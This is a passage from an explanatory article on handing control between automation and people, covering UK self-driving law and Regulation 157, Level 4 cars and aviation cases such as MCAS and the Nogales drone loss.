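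The immunity ends when the person takes control, or when the time allowed for responding runs out. This fits well with Regulation 157, under which the car's log would record both moments. An ordinary user of an authorised system would also be less likely to face a prosecution like that of the Tempe operator, though this would not apply to a test driver employed to supervise. The rule's weakness is that someone who is still confused about what is happening becomes legally responsible as a driver when the time runs out. Nobody supervising a Level 2 car gets any immunity, however much of the driving the software does.

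The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would allow pilots of self-driving passenger services from spring 2026 and aimed to have the whole Act in operation in the second half of 2027. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, updated in May 2026, still describes the older system, in which Great Britain lists self-driving vehicles under a 2018 law.

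### Removing the handover altogether

One proposal is to avoid transferring control during the journey, since so many accidents happened around a transfer. In an interview with The Air Current, aviation certification consultant Anna Dietrich described giving software every task needed for a function as "vertically applied automation". She considers it generally safer because it reduces or removes errors in the interaction between person and machine. A successful example in aviation is the computers that control jet engines, which manage fuel flow better than a pilot could. On the roads, a Level 4 car that stops by itself when it cannot continue does not need anyone to wake up and take the wheel.

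The experiments on takeovers and reminders support her. No alarm can fix a handover that comes three seconds before a wall.

The objection to software with nobody to take over is that it has to handle everything, including its own faults. MCAS was meant to be self-contained, but when its sensor failed on the flight from Denpasar, the crew survived because they could switch it off. A system that cannot rely on a person also has to meet a higher standard, which costs money. Garmin avoided the standard for airliner landing systems because Autoland was for emergencies only.

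Removing the pilot from the vehicle may just move the handover elsewhere. Reliable Robotics, which is developing an autopilot for every phase of flight, plans eventually to have the pilot work from the ground and remain accountable for the flight. At Nogales the pilot was already on the ground, and the aircraft was lost because of an error in transferring control between two consoles.

The argument for removal is strongest where designers have shown that the software can reach a safe state alone. A car on a motorway can usually stop, so Regulation 157 can treat the driver's response as desirable rather than essential. An aircraft at 35,000 feet has to keep flying until it lands, so an autopilot that has lost its speed readings still needs either a pilot who is ready or a way to fly without them.
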